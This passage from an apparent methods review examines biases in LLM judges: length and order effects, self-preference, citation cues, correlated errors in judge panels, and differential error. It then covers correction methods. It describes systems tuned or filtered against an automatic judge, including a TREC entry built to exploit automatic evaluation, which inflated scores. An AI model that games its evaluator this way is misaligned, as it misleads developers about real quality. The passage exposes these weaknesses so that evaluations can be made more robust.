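Newer judges also rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. The researchers did not control what the extra words contained, so longer answers may have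 ranked higher because they were more complete.

People can prefer long answers even more than judges do. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared people with four open judges on answers to scientific questions. On ResearchQA, a set of 169 pairs, an increase of one standard deviation in relative length made people 21.4 percentage points more likely to choose an answer. For the three judges with a significant length effect, the increase was 5.9 to 11.2 points. On SciArena, a set of 12,249 comparisons by researchers, people showed no reliable length preference, but some of the same judges strongly favored longer answers. A developer therefore has to compare the judge with people on the kind of question being tested.

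Judges may differ on length because they weigh the same qualities differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. But the attributes they disagreed on were often important, and their agreement on factual accuracy was only 64.2%.

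### Order of presentation

Of the features covered here, only the order in which the answers are shown can't reflect their quality. Soumik measured the effect of order by showing the judges two identical answers, and no judge's bias score exceeded 0.04. But judges are likely to call identical answers a tie, so this test doesn't show how order affects their choice between two different answers of similar quality.

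The effect appears larger on real answers in the same study. Soumik ran each judge on 400 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, showing each pair in both orders, and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. The share of ties rose by 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the judge. Order, or in a few cases random variation between calls, must have changed at least that share of verdicts.

Older open models are far less stable. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. Swapping the answers reversed the winner on 55.4% of pairs, from 42.1% for Qwen to 78.8% for Gemma. Randomness alone can't explain Gemma's rate. If a judge chooses the answer it prefers with probability p each time, regardless of order, then:

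Chance of a reversal = 2p(1 − p)

A judge that ignored the content and chose the first answer with probability p would pick the same answer in both orders at most 50% of the time, when p is 0.5. If p were 0.88, swapping the order would reverse 79% of its verdicts, which is about Gemma's rate. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging cancels such a preference, but it leaves many pairs tied and so discards information about which answer is better.

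### Why raw self-preference scores mislead

A judge may rank its own model's answers highly because it favors them or because they are good, so comparing judges' raw self-rankings can mislead. In results from Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol appears to favor its own answers more than Claude Opus 5 does, even though Opus ranked its own above 99.4% of competing answers and Sol ranked its own above 89.5%. Sol gave its answers an average rank of 1.7, while the other seven judges gave them about 4.7. Opus gave its answers an average rank of 1.0, and the other seven judges gave them about 2.0.

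One solution is to measure quality separately. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a "gold judgment" of the answer's quality from the score the judge gives its own answer. Ansari and colleagues need no such standard, because they compare different judges on the same answer:

Answer rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

All eight judges favored their own answers, by 0.32 to 2.94 places in the ranking (1.22 on average). The answers carried no model names, and adding the names slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a subset of the questions. Removing the grading criteria made almost no difference. The judges seem to respond to something in the text, such as its style or reasoning. The physician review is incomplete, so we don't know whether a judge's ranking of its own answers or the other judges' ranking of them was closer to an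 expert's.

Judges show a smaller preference for answers from related models. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from the judge from that family than from the other three judges. Here too, the raw comparison was misleading. It put the bias at 16.0 points for Qwen, which wrote the best answers, and at −0.4 for Yi, which wrote the worst. With the answers held constant, the bias was 7.6 points for both.

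Judges may prefer text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. They assigned about twice the probability per token (a word or part of a word) to such text, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. This doesn't establish that familiarity causes the preference, since good writing may also be easier to predict.

### Twenty models with mixed results

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found preferences both for and against a model's own answers. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday tasks, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers. Two answers counted as equal in quality if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

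LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders 74.1% of the time. When it compared two other models' answers, it chose the designated answer in both orders 43.4% of the time. The difference, 0.307, is its self-preference score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, −0.229. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored others' and three were close to neutral.

These scores rely on two other judges, GPT-5 and Gemini, to identify answers of equal quality. The rank correlation between the two judges' scores was only 0.66, and when three experts grouped answers of similar quality, their groups matched the automatic classification on 79.8% of pairs. Although the experts saw deliberately difficult cases, some pairs classified as equal probably differ in quality.

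The baseline also has a weakness: either of the two outside answers can be the designated one, so it mainly reflects how often a model makes the same choice when the order changes. A model that writes lists and favors them when judging would have a positive score even if it rated other models' lists just as highly. A negative score may only mean that a model rates its own answers lower than GPT-5 and Gemini rate them. The study is good evidence that models differ in how they treat their own answers, but it doesn't show that self-preference alone causes those differences.

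### Self-preference in checking claims

In the studies so far, judges chose the answer they preferred. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) tested whether judges also overlook factual errors in answers written by the same model. For each of 275 questions, a model changed one fact throughout the source passages, such as changing a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote answers from the altered passages. All three then checked every answer against the original passages without being told about the change.

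Self-preference effect = how often the matching judge flags an error − average for the other two judges on the same answers

When an answer repeated the planted error, the matching judge was about as likely to catch it as the other two judges (a difference of −0.5 points, 95% interval −2.7 to +1.7). When an answer avoided the error, the matching judge raised flags 4.3 points less often (interval 2.0 to 6.6).

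An answer in the second group can avoid the planted error and still contain others, so the matching judge's fewer flags on this group aren't necessarily fewer false alarms. A reviewer checked 25 flags on these answers and found that 22 pointed to other real errors, two were on answers that had repeated the planted error after all, and one was unclear. Selvam and Ghosh conclude that the gap is not evidence of leniency. Their argument explains why these answers get flagged, but not why the matching judge raises fewer flags, since all three judges read the same answers. If most of the flags are correct, the matching judge may be missing some of its own model's errors, though 25 cases are too few to settle this.

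The table puts the four studies on similar scales. An answer that moves up one place in a ranking of eight beats one more of the other seven, so 1.22 places is about 17 percentage points of win rate.

| Study | Judge's task | Are all judges compared on the same answers? | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari and colleagues | Rank eight medical answers | Yes | 17 more comparisons won in every 100 |
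| Awuni and colleagues | Choose between two answers | Yes | 6.7 more support for related models |
| Yang and colleagues | Choose between two answers | No | From −23 to +31 |
| Selvam and Ghosh | Find errors using source passages | Yes | 0.5 fewer flags on planted errors, 4.3 fewer on other answers |

The effect seems smaller when a judge checks facts against a passage than when it chooses the better answer. This is plausible, because checking facts depends less on the judge's preferences. But the studies used different models and questions, and nobody has given the same judges both tasks on the same answers.

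### Citations and the support they give

A judge might reward an answer for having citations even if they don't support its claims, as people sometimes do. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analyzed about 12,000 votes by users who compared two answers from AI search systems. Answers with more citations won more often. In a sample of about 800 conversations, the association with winning was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (a coefficient of 0.273) as for supporting ones (0.285). A language model labeled the citations, so some labels may be wrong. Researchers who voted in *SciArena* (2025) preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations, so they seem more careful.

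Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their diversity, which is high when an answer cites many sources about equally often. Four citations to four sources have a diversity of 2 bits, while four citations to one source have a diversity of 0. On SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 points with human raters and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the four judges. The same increase in the number of citations lowered the chance by 3.5 points with human raters, who may have disliked repeated citations to the same sources, since that is often what a higher count means when diversity is constant. The effect of the number of citations varied among the judges. It was a drop of 12.8 points with Skywork, a model trained to score answers, and was not significant with two others.

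People in both datasets could open the cited sources, but the judges had only the answers, so they could not check whether the sources supported the claims. Their stronger preference for diversity must have come from how the citations looked or from what the models had learned about the sources in training. This preference is not necessarily an error, because diverse citations may be a sign of better research.

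In another test, Hou and colleagues changed only the reference lists of the ResearchQA answers. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles made the judges 6 to 20 points less likely to choose an answer. Swapping the web links between references, which sends readers to the wrong sources, reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points. Wrong years in the past also reduced it more than years in the future, even though future years are obviously impossible. The judges' choices were therefore a poor guide to whether a reader could use the references.

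A more direct test would add citations to an answer without changing its claim. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) has a model add one or two invented references and academic jargon to a wrong answer while keeping its claim the same. But it also makes the correct answer more casual and hesitant, so a changed verdict could come from the changes to either answer. None of these studies shows how much a judge with access to the sources would reward a citation that supports nothing. GPT-4o's leniency toward weak support at TREC 2024 suggests that access alone doesn't stop judges from rewarding poor citations.

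### What debiasing prompts achieve

Soumik compared nine strategies for reducing bias. The most successful on MT-Bench combined scoring both answers on five criteria, reasoning step by step, and repeating the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, with conflicting verdicts counted as ties. The table shows the judges' agreement with human labels on MT-Bench and with the known correct verdicts on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The last column gives the length score under the combined strategy.

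| Judge | MT-Bench, simple prompt | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, simple prompt | LLMBar, combined | Length score, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% | 0.32 |

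Only Claude's and Flash's gains on MT-Bench remain significant after correction for 20 comparisons. Claude also gained 7.3 points from step-by-step reasoning alone, a gain that is significant in a regression but not in a simpler paired test.

Some of the gains may come from judges calling more ties. People called a tie on 24% of the MT-Bench pairs, while every judge except Claude called one on 3% or 4% with the simple prompt. The combined strategy raised those judges' rates to between 16% and 21%. On LLMBar, where a tie is always wrong, swapping the order without the other two measures lowered every judge's agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Step-by-step reasoning without the swap raised Claude's agreement there from 74% to 87%.

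Better agreement with people did not mean less bias. Under the combined strategy, Claude's preference for markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its length score rose from −0.12 to 0.14. Length scores rose for every judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced the preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no strategy reliably reduced the preference for length. Telling a judge to avoid length bias may do little. When Hou and colleagues added this instruction, at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same.

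Prompts can also reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues asked the more biased models to choose a winner on each of five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and used the majority choice as the verdict. This reduced the models' self-preference scores by 31.5% on average.

### Panels of judges

Evaluators often use several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel. Whether they do depends on φ, the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If k judges are equally reliable, the variance of their average error is:

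Panel variance = single-judge variance × (φ + (1 − φ) ÷ k)

More judges reduce the second term, which comes from their independent errors, but not the first, which comes from the errors they share. The same relationship gives the number of independent judges that would be as informative as the panel:

Effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured φ for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is similar to checking whether a source supports a claim. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as the correct answer. φ was 0.391, so the nine judges gave as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same φ could not raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

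A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had made their errors independently, the vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent errors. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. People disagreed strongly on about a third of the items, so some of the judges' shared errors may be defensible readings.

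Giving better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even when the weights were based on the correct answers. A panel can still be sensible when nobody knows which judge is best, because finding that out requires human labels.

Averaging judges also doesn't remove a bias they share. All five judges in Soumik's study prefer markdown, so their average would still show a markdown preference of 0.53. It would also show a length preference of 0.18. A panel reduces self-preference much more, because each judge favors a different model. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers 2.94 places higher than the other judges did, but as one of eight judges it would raise their average rank by only 0.37 places.

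This dilution is weaker if several judges are related to the same system. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel balanced across four families with panels in which one judge was related to one of the candidates, and the winner changed on 18.5% of pairs. Judges from families that produced neither system therefore seem safer when the two systems are close.

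## How can a biased judge inflate a measured improvement?

Suppose a judge passes or fails each answer, and a system's true rate is the share of its answers that careful people would pass. The judge passes most of the good answers and, by mistake, some of the bad ones, so its pass rate is:

Judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first product is the share of answers that are good and pass, and the second is the share that are bad and pass. Since Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the formula simplifies to:

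Judged rate = true rate × J + (1 − specificity)

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 has a J of 0.65. It gives a system with a true rate of 0.70 a score of 0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 = 0.755, which is 5.5 points too high. The same judge gives a system with a true rate of 0.95 a score of 0.918, about three points too low, because that system produces few bad answers that the judge could pass by mistake.

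If the judge has the same error rates on two systems, the term (1 − specificity) cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The measured gap is then J times the true gap, the relationship that Collot and colleagues use to choose judges. J cannot exceed 1, so a judge with equal error rates can shrink a gain but not enlarge or create one. A judge can systematically inflate an improvement only if its error rates differ between the two systems, which is called differential error.

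### A false gain of six points

Suppose systems A and B are equally good, and the judge recognizes their good answers equally often. But B's mistakes are harder to spot, perhaps because its unsupported claims stay closer to the wording of their sources.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Good answers that pass | 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 | 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 |
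| Bad answers that pass | 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.090 | 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.150 |
| Judged rate | 0.755 | 0.815 |

B appears six points better than A. It could be much worse and still look as good, because the judge would score it 0.755 if its true rate were only 0.57.

For two systems with the same true rate, the false gain is:

False gain = true rate × (sensitivity on B − sensitivity on A) + (1 − true rate) × (specificity on A − specificity on B)

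In the example, the judge's bias adds 0.70 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, or six points, to the measured improvement. As systems improve, they produce fewer bad answers, so a difference in specificity matters less and a difference in sensitivity matters more. At a true rate of 0.95, the same specificity difference would add only one point, while a sensitivity difference of 0.10 would add 9.5 points. A preference for longer or better-formatted answers could create either difference.

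Comparing J for the two systems can miss this problem. If the judge's sensitivity is five points higher on B than on A and its specificity five points lower, J is the same for both. The formula still adds five points to B's measured rate, whatever the true rate.

If the verdicts are independent, the six-point gap would be statistically significant in a standard test about 18% of the time with 100 questions and about 91% of the time with 1,000.

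The error can also mislead a developer who is choosing between two changes to system A. One change raises the true rate from 0.70 to 0.73, and the judge's score rises by two points. The other leaves the true rate at 0.70 but makes mistakes harder to spot, as in system B, and the judge's score rises by six points. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring change will choose the one that didn't raise the true rate. Automated searches can make such choices many times. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) argues from experience with production systems that these searches tend to exploit a judge's errors instead of averaging them out.

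### Wrong winners in real data

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found differential error large enough to reverse a comparison. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with known correct answers. Two other models judged whether each answer was correct. The gaps in the table are Gemma's score minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

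| Subject and judge | True gap | Measured gap | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Math, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

In biology, both judges scored Gemma too low and Qwen too high, so Gemma looked clearly worse although it was the better model. A preference for related models can't explain this, since Gemma 4 underrated a model from its own family and made nearly the same error as Mistral Large. In mathematics, the models were practically equal, but both judges put Qwen ahead. The 95% intervals of all four measured gaps exclude zero, so a developer who looked only at either judge's scores would have been confident in the wrong conclusion each time.

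The mathematics results also show that similar values of J do not rule out a false gap. Gemma 4's values were 0.64 and 0.67, a difference well within the margin of error, yet it still produced a false gap of nearly four points. These were exam questions with a single correct answer, which should be easier to judge than long answers with citations. Distortions of 16 or 17 points are probably not typical, however, because the judge's J on Gemma's biology answers was exceptionally low.

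### False positives at high agreement

A judge can agree well with people overall and still show differential error. If people labeled the same number of answers from systems A and B, the judge would agree with them on 84.5% of answers, with a kappa of 0.60. Many studies would accept these figures, but both are calculated across the two systems together, so they can't show that the judge's mistakes favor B.

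Arawjo (2026) tested this with simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. The groups of answers had the same true quality, but the judge overrated one by up to 0.3 standard deviations, about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Arawjo varied the judge's random error from almost none to far more than the real variation in quality, then ran standard significance tests on the judge's scores. Because the groups had the same true quality, a test at the usual 5% level should find a significant gap in only 5% of repetitions.

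For scores on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when the judge's agreement with human labels was about 0.80 to 0.90, and the rate returned to 5% only above 0.99. Researchers often call agreement above 0.80 "almost perfect". The pattern held for several agreement measures, including a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa reduced false positives, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce a false positive about 37% of the time.

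A judge that agrees more closely with human scores can produce more false positives, because its scores contain less random error to hide a bias. Suppose a judge scores system B 0.3 standard deviations too high, and a developer compares 100 answers from each system. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.45 with human scores, the false gap would be significant in about 16% of tests. At a correlation of 0.89, it would be significant in about 47%.

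Developers should still prefer accurate judges. In the simulations, the size of the bias did not depend on the random error, but a real judge that agrees better with people may also be less biased. Even so, a judge with high agreement can be biased enough to create a false result.

Arawjo also constructed a case from real essays and real judge scores. Students learning English had written 860 essays on four topics. Trained raters' average scores for the topics ranged from 3.06 to 3.15 on a five-point scale, with no significant difference (p = 0.47). Six language models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, also scored the essays, and the average of their scores was used as the judge's score.

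On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, this panel's weighted kappa with the human scores was 0.66, which researchers call "substantial agreement". Yet the panel's scores differed significantly between topics overall (p = 0.0002) and in three of the six pairs of topics. Essays on distance learning scored 0.17 points below essays on positive attitudes. The false difference between topics arose mainly because the panel scored essays on being busy about 0.15 points too high and those on distance learning slightly too low.

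The researcher in this scenario did most of what guidelines recommend, including random sampling, two human raters and a panel of judges. Repeating the human sampling 300 times gave a median kappa of 0.63, so the reassuring agreement did not come from an unusual sample. The case compares essay topics rather than competing systems, and Arawjo chose the topics because their human scores were so similar. It therefore shows that a false finding can pass the usual checks, but not how often this happens in published work.

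A biased judge can also hide a real gain. In another of Arawjo's examples, which uses synthetic data, a new prompt improved written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter. The judge gave longer feedback higher scores, so it measured a change of −0.08 points, even though its agreement with human scores was 0.83.

False positives were most common in an extreme test in which the groups had the same human labels but different judges scored them. Depending on the statistical test, 57% to 97% of comparisons showed a difference that did not exist. A developer who compares a new system's scores with scores from an earlier judge risks the same error, and can avoid it by having one judge score both systems.

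### Circularity and the UMBRELA study

Differential error can also come from circularity, where the system being evaluated uses the evaluation's own model, prompts or nuggets. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that developers may adopt the judge's methods unknowingly, for example through training data. Selvam and Ghosh warn that evaluation may also become circular when the judge and the system come from the same model family.

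*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* uses BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by keywords, to illustrate the problem. If BM25's top ten documents were defined as the relevant ones, BM25 would get a perfect score for its top ten results, and a better search method that found different documents would score lower. Likewise, if a language model's verdicts define what is correct, the evaluation can't show that another system's judgment is better than the model's.

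Clarke and Dietz used passage rankings from TREC 2024 to simulate circularity, where the same judge is used both to improve systems and to score them. They sorted each system's passages by relevance grades from the automatic judge UMBRELA, then scored the new lists once with those grades and once with human labels. The scores from human labels rose consistently, so the sorting did improve the systems. But the system rankings based on UMBRELA's grades and on human labels agreed less than they had before the sorting.

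| Systems compared | Kendall's tau, original lists | Kendall's tau, lists sorted by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

Some later summaries give the fall as 0.89 to 0.63, but the 0.89 is for all 75 systems, including the weakest. Among the top 60, the share of system pairs that UMBRELA and people ranked differently rose from about 8% to 18%.

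UMBRELA's grades also gave some systems much higher scores than human labels did. Clarke and Dietz used NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a list has its most relevant passages near the top. Twelve of the sorted systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades, which would leave almost no room for improvement, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

Part of the fall in tau may come from noise in the human ranking, which covers only 27 questions, rather than from bias in the judge. Sorting all lists by the same grades made the systems more alike, so this noise matters more. The tau for the top 5 systems is based on only ten pairs. The simulation was also a worst case, because the systems used exactly the grades that UMBRELA later used to score them.

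Two real submissions to the contest show that a system can get an inflated score without using the judge's exact grades, and that using a judge can also improve a system. Clarke and Dietz describe one entry that a team designed to exploit automatic evaluation, using GPT-4o and a different published prompt. It ranked fifth under UMBRELA but 28th under human assessment. The same team's second entry used a language model to reorder the contest's baseline ranking. This raised the baseline from ninth to fourth under human assessment and from seventh to third under UMBRELA, so UMBRELA measured this improvement fairly accurately.

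### Checking drafts with the judge

The same mixture of real and false improvement can occur in long answers. Suppose the developers of A and B have the judge check every cited sentence and delete the ones it fails. The true rate is now the share of sentences that their sources support, and the error rates are those in the first table. If the judge repeats its verdicts in the final evaluation, it will pass every remaining sentence, and both systems will score 1.00. Their true rates will be:

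System A: 0.665 ÷ 0.755 = 0.88

System B: 0.665 ÷ 0.815 = 0.82

A has improved by 18 points and B by about 12, but the judge's scores show gains of more than 24 and more than 18. The judge's scores no longer distinguish the two systems, although A is now six points better. Deleting sentences can also remove useful facts, which a citation score won't show.

*Insider Knowledge* tested how much such access can raise scores on long reports with citations. Dietz and colleagues used 19 report requests from a TREC 2024 contest and documents in Chinese, Russian and Persian. Human assessors had written 10 to 20 nuggets for most requests, without help from a language model. The automatic judge, based on Llama 3.3 70B, looked for these nuggets in each report and checked the citations.

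Dietz and colleagues gave their own system access to the judge's prompt for checking citations, and its citation support rose by 18% to 20% relative to its earlier score. Access to the human-written nuggets raised nugget recall by 44% to 59%. With both, the system scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on nugget recall, nugget density, the share of relevant sentences and citation support. They do not consider these results real achievements.

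Full access to the nuggets is an extreme case, but a system may be able to guess some of them. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, the system proposed a question that was on the assessors' list, without having seen the list. The question was how much a court had ordered the manufacturer, Bayer, to pay the plaintiff Dewayne Johnson. So even nuggets written by people may not be independent of what a model would produce. The risk is probably greater when people only edit a model's draft, as in some of the TREC evaluations.

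The study doesn't show how much of the increase was false, because no independent assessors scored the reports. The researchers read two reports on the same request, one from the basic system and one from a version with access to evaluation material. They disagreed about which contained more relevant facts, and one found the second report's citations more faithful. That finding is plausible, since removing unsupported citations should help readers too.

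### Automatic and human scores at TREC 2025

Dietz and colleagues then entered several versions of the system in TREC 2025. In the RAGTIME track, where a language model checked citations, removing citations that failed the judge's check raised support from 0.83 to 0.99. The filtered versions all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the RAG track, where people checked citations, scores for the different methods ranged from 0.59 to 0.80.

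The difference between 0.99 and 0.80 does not measure inflation, because the two tracks are not directly comparable. They used different questions and documents, and the RAG track gives half credit for partial support. The RAG track's range also compares different methods, so it does not show how filtering affected any one of them. We can't tell from the human scores how people would have judged the RAGTIME reports.

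The pattern still fits the calculation for systems A and B, in which the judge gave both systems the same score after filtering although a real difference remained. Dietz and colleagues conclude that they exposed a weakness in the automatic check. A direct test would have people label a random sample of the RAGTIME citations, from reports with and without the filter. If they also found that support rose from 0.83 to 0.99, the judge would not have inflated the improvement.

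DRAGUN also relied on human assessors. Keeping only sentences that covered the system's own nuggets raised its score there from 0.166 to 0.173, but the change was not significant. The same kind of filter had raised several automatic scores in the earlier experiment.

### Keeping the judge separate from development

The simplest protection is to hide the evaluation criteria so that developers can't build their systems around them. This works only if a model can't guess the criteria. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests testing this by asking a language model to predict the hidden nuggets or labels, then replacing the human-written ones with the predictions. If the scores and rankings hardly change, hiding the criteria offers little protection. Other researchers also can't check hidden criteria for mistakes.

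A second protection is to use one judge during development and a different one for the final evaluation. Suppose the developers of system A filter its sentences with the first judge, and the second judge has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently. The second judge would give the filtered system a score of 0.88 × 0.65 + 0.30 = 0.87, a gain of about 12 points. This is less than the true gain of 18 points, as expected when a judge's error rates are the same before and after the change. The first judge would show a gain of more than 24 points.

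In practice, two judges share some of their errors, as Kohli's panel of nine models did, so the second judge's result would probably lie in between. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* warns that even judges from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. It recommends using several judges and leaving out the vote of any that is related to the system being tested. It also describes how Valence, which builds AI coaching software, found that its automatic scores were higher than human assessments. Valence now uses separate models for writing and scoring, and checks the scores against human labels. If the development judge shows a much larger gain than the reserved judge, the system has probably adapted to the development judge's errors.

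An evaluation can be blinded by hiding the systems' names from the judge or by hiding the judge's model and prompt from developers. Hiding names is easy but may do little, since judges in Ansari and colleagues' study favored their own answers even without names. Hiding the model and prompt does more against circularity, because developers can't test their systems against that judge. Dietz and colleagues recommend platforms that run evaluations without revealing the test material, such as the one behind TREC Auto-Judge. Readers still need to know the model and prompt to interpret the scores. Evaluators could publish both after the contest, but they would then need a new prompt, and preferably a new judge, for the next one.

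None of these measures would have prevented the false gain in the first example. System B had never used the judge or seen its criteria. Its mistakes were harder to spot, and a second judge might miss them too. To detect this kind of error, people have to label answers from both systems, and the evaluator has to calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each. This takes many labels because only bad answers provide information about specificity. With 100 labeled answers per system, about 30 from each would be bad, and a test would detect the difference between specificities of 0.70 and 0.50 only about a third of the time.

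## How can a small set of human labels correct judge scores?

When an evaluation is too large for people to label every answer, they can label a random sample. Comparing these labels with the judge's scores shows how the judge errs, so an evaluator can correct the judge's average score. The two main methods are the Rogan–Gladen correction and prediction-powered inference. The Rogan–Gladen correction adjusts this average using the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference starts with the human average on the sample and uses the judge's scores on the other answers to make it more precise.

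### Working backward from the error rates

A judge's pass rate is the true rate times J, plus (1 − specificity). Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

Corrected rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. In the example of systems A and B, which are equally good although the judge scores B six points higher, each system's own error rates give:

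System A: (0.755 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.65 = 0.70

System B: (0.815 + 0.50 − 1) ÷ 0.45 = 0.70

The false gain disappears. In practice, however, the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from a limited number of labels, and dividing by J magnifies the mistakes in those estimates. The variance of the corrected rate has three sources:

Variance = (judge term + good-answer term + bad-answer term) ÷ J²

Judge term = judged rate × (1 − judged rate) ÷ number of judged answers

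Good-answer term = true rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of good answers labeled

Bad-answer term = (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ number of bad answers labeled

Judging more answers reduces only the first term. Suppose people check 200 random answers from system A and label 140 of them good and 60 bad, and the judge scores so many answers that the first term is negligible. The corrected rate then has a 95% margin of error of 6.6 points. The plain average of the 200 human labels has a margin of 6.4 points, so using the judge has not made the estimate more precise.

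Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, J has to be at least 0.71 even in the most favorable case, when half of the answers are good. When 90% are good, J has to be at least 0.86. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers, and none met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, which appears to be an easier benchmark.

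With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human votes on a tenth of the Chatbot Arena comparisons, the correction reduced the bias (the average error) in six chatbots' win rates to nearly zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

### Starting from the human average

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the same labels:

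Corrected mean = human mean on the labeled answers + weight × (judge mean on all answers − judge mean on the labeled answers)

Suppose people pass 68% of the labeled answers. The judge passes 78% of those answers and 80% of all answers. With a weight of 1:

0.68 + 1 × (0.80 − 0.78) = 0.70

The judge scored the labeled answers ten points too high, so the formula subtracts ten points from its overall score of 0.80. Equivalently, the labeled answers seem to have been slightly worse than the rest, so the formula adds two points to the human average. The judge's general leniency cancels out because it raises both of the judge's means.

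A weight of 1 can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone if the judge's scores are noisy. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by choosing the weight from the data:

Weight = covariance of human and judge scores ÷ variance of judge scores

The best weight is the slope of a regression line, the average rise in the human score when the judge's score rises by one point. If the judge's scores are uncorrelated with the human scores, the weight is zero and the estimate is the human mean. For system A the best weight is 0.74, which would change the estimate in the example from 0.70 to 0.695. The original version compares the labeled answers with the unlabeled ones instead of with all answers, but it uses a slightly smaller weight, so the estimate is the same.

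The table gives the 95% margins of error for the two systems, again with 200 randomly chosen answers from each labeled by humans and a very large number scored by the judge.

| Method | System A (J = 0.65) | System B (J = 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.4 points | ±6.4 points |
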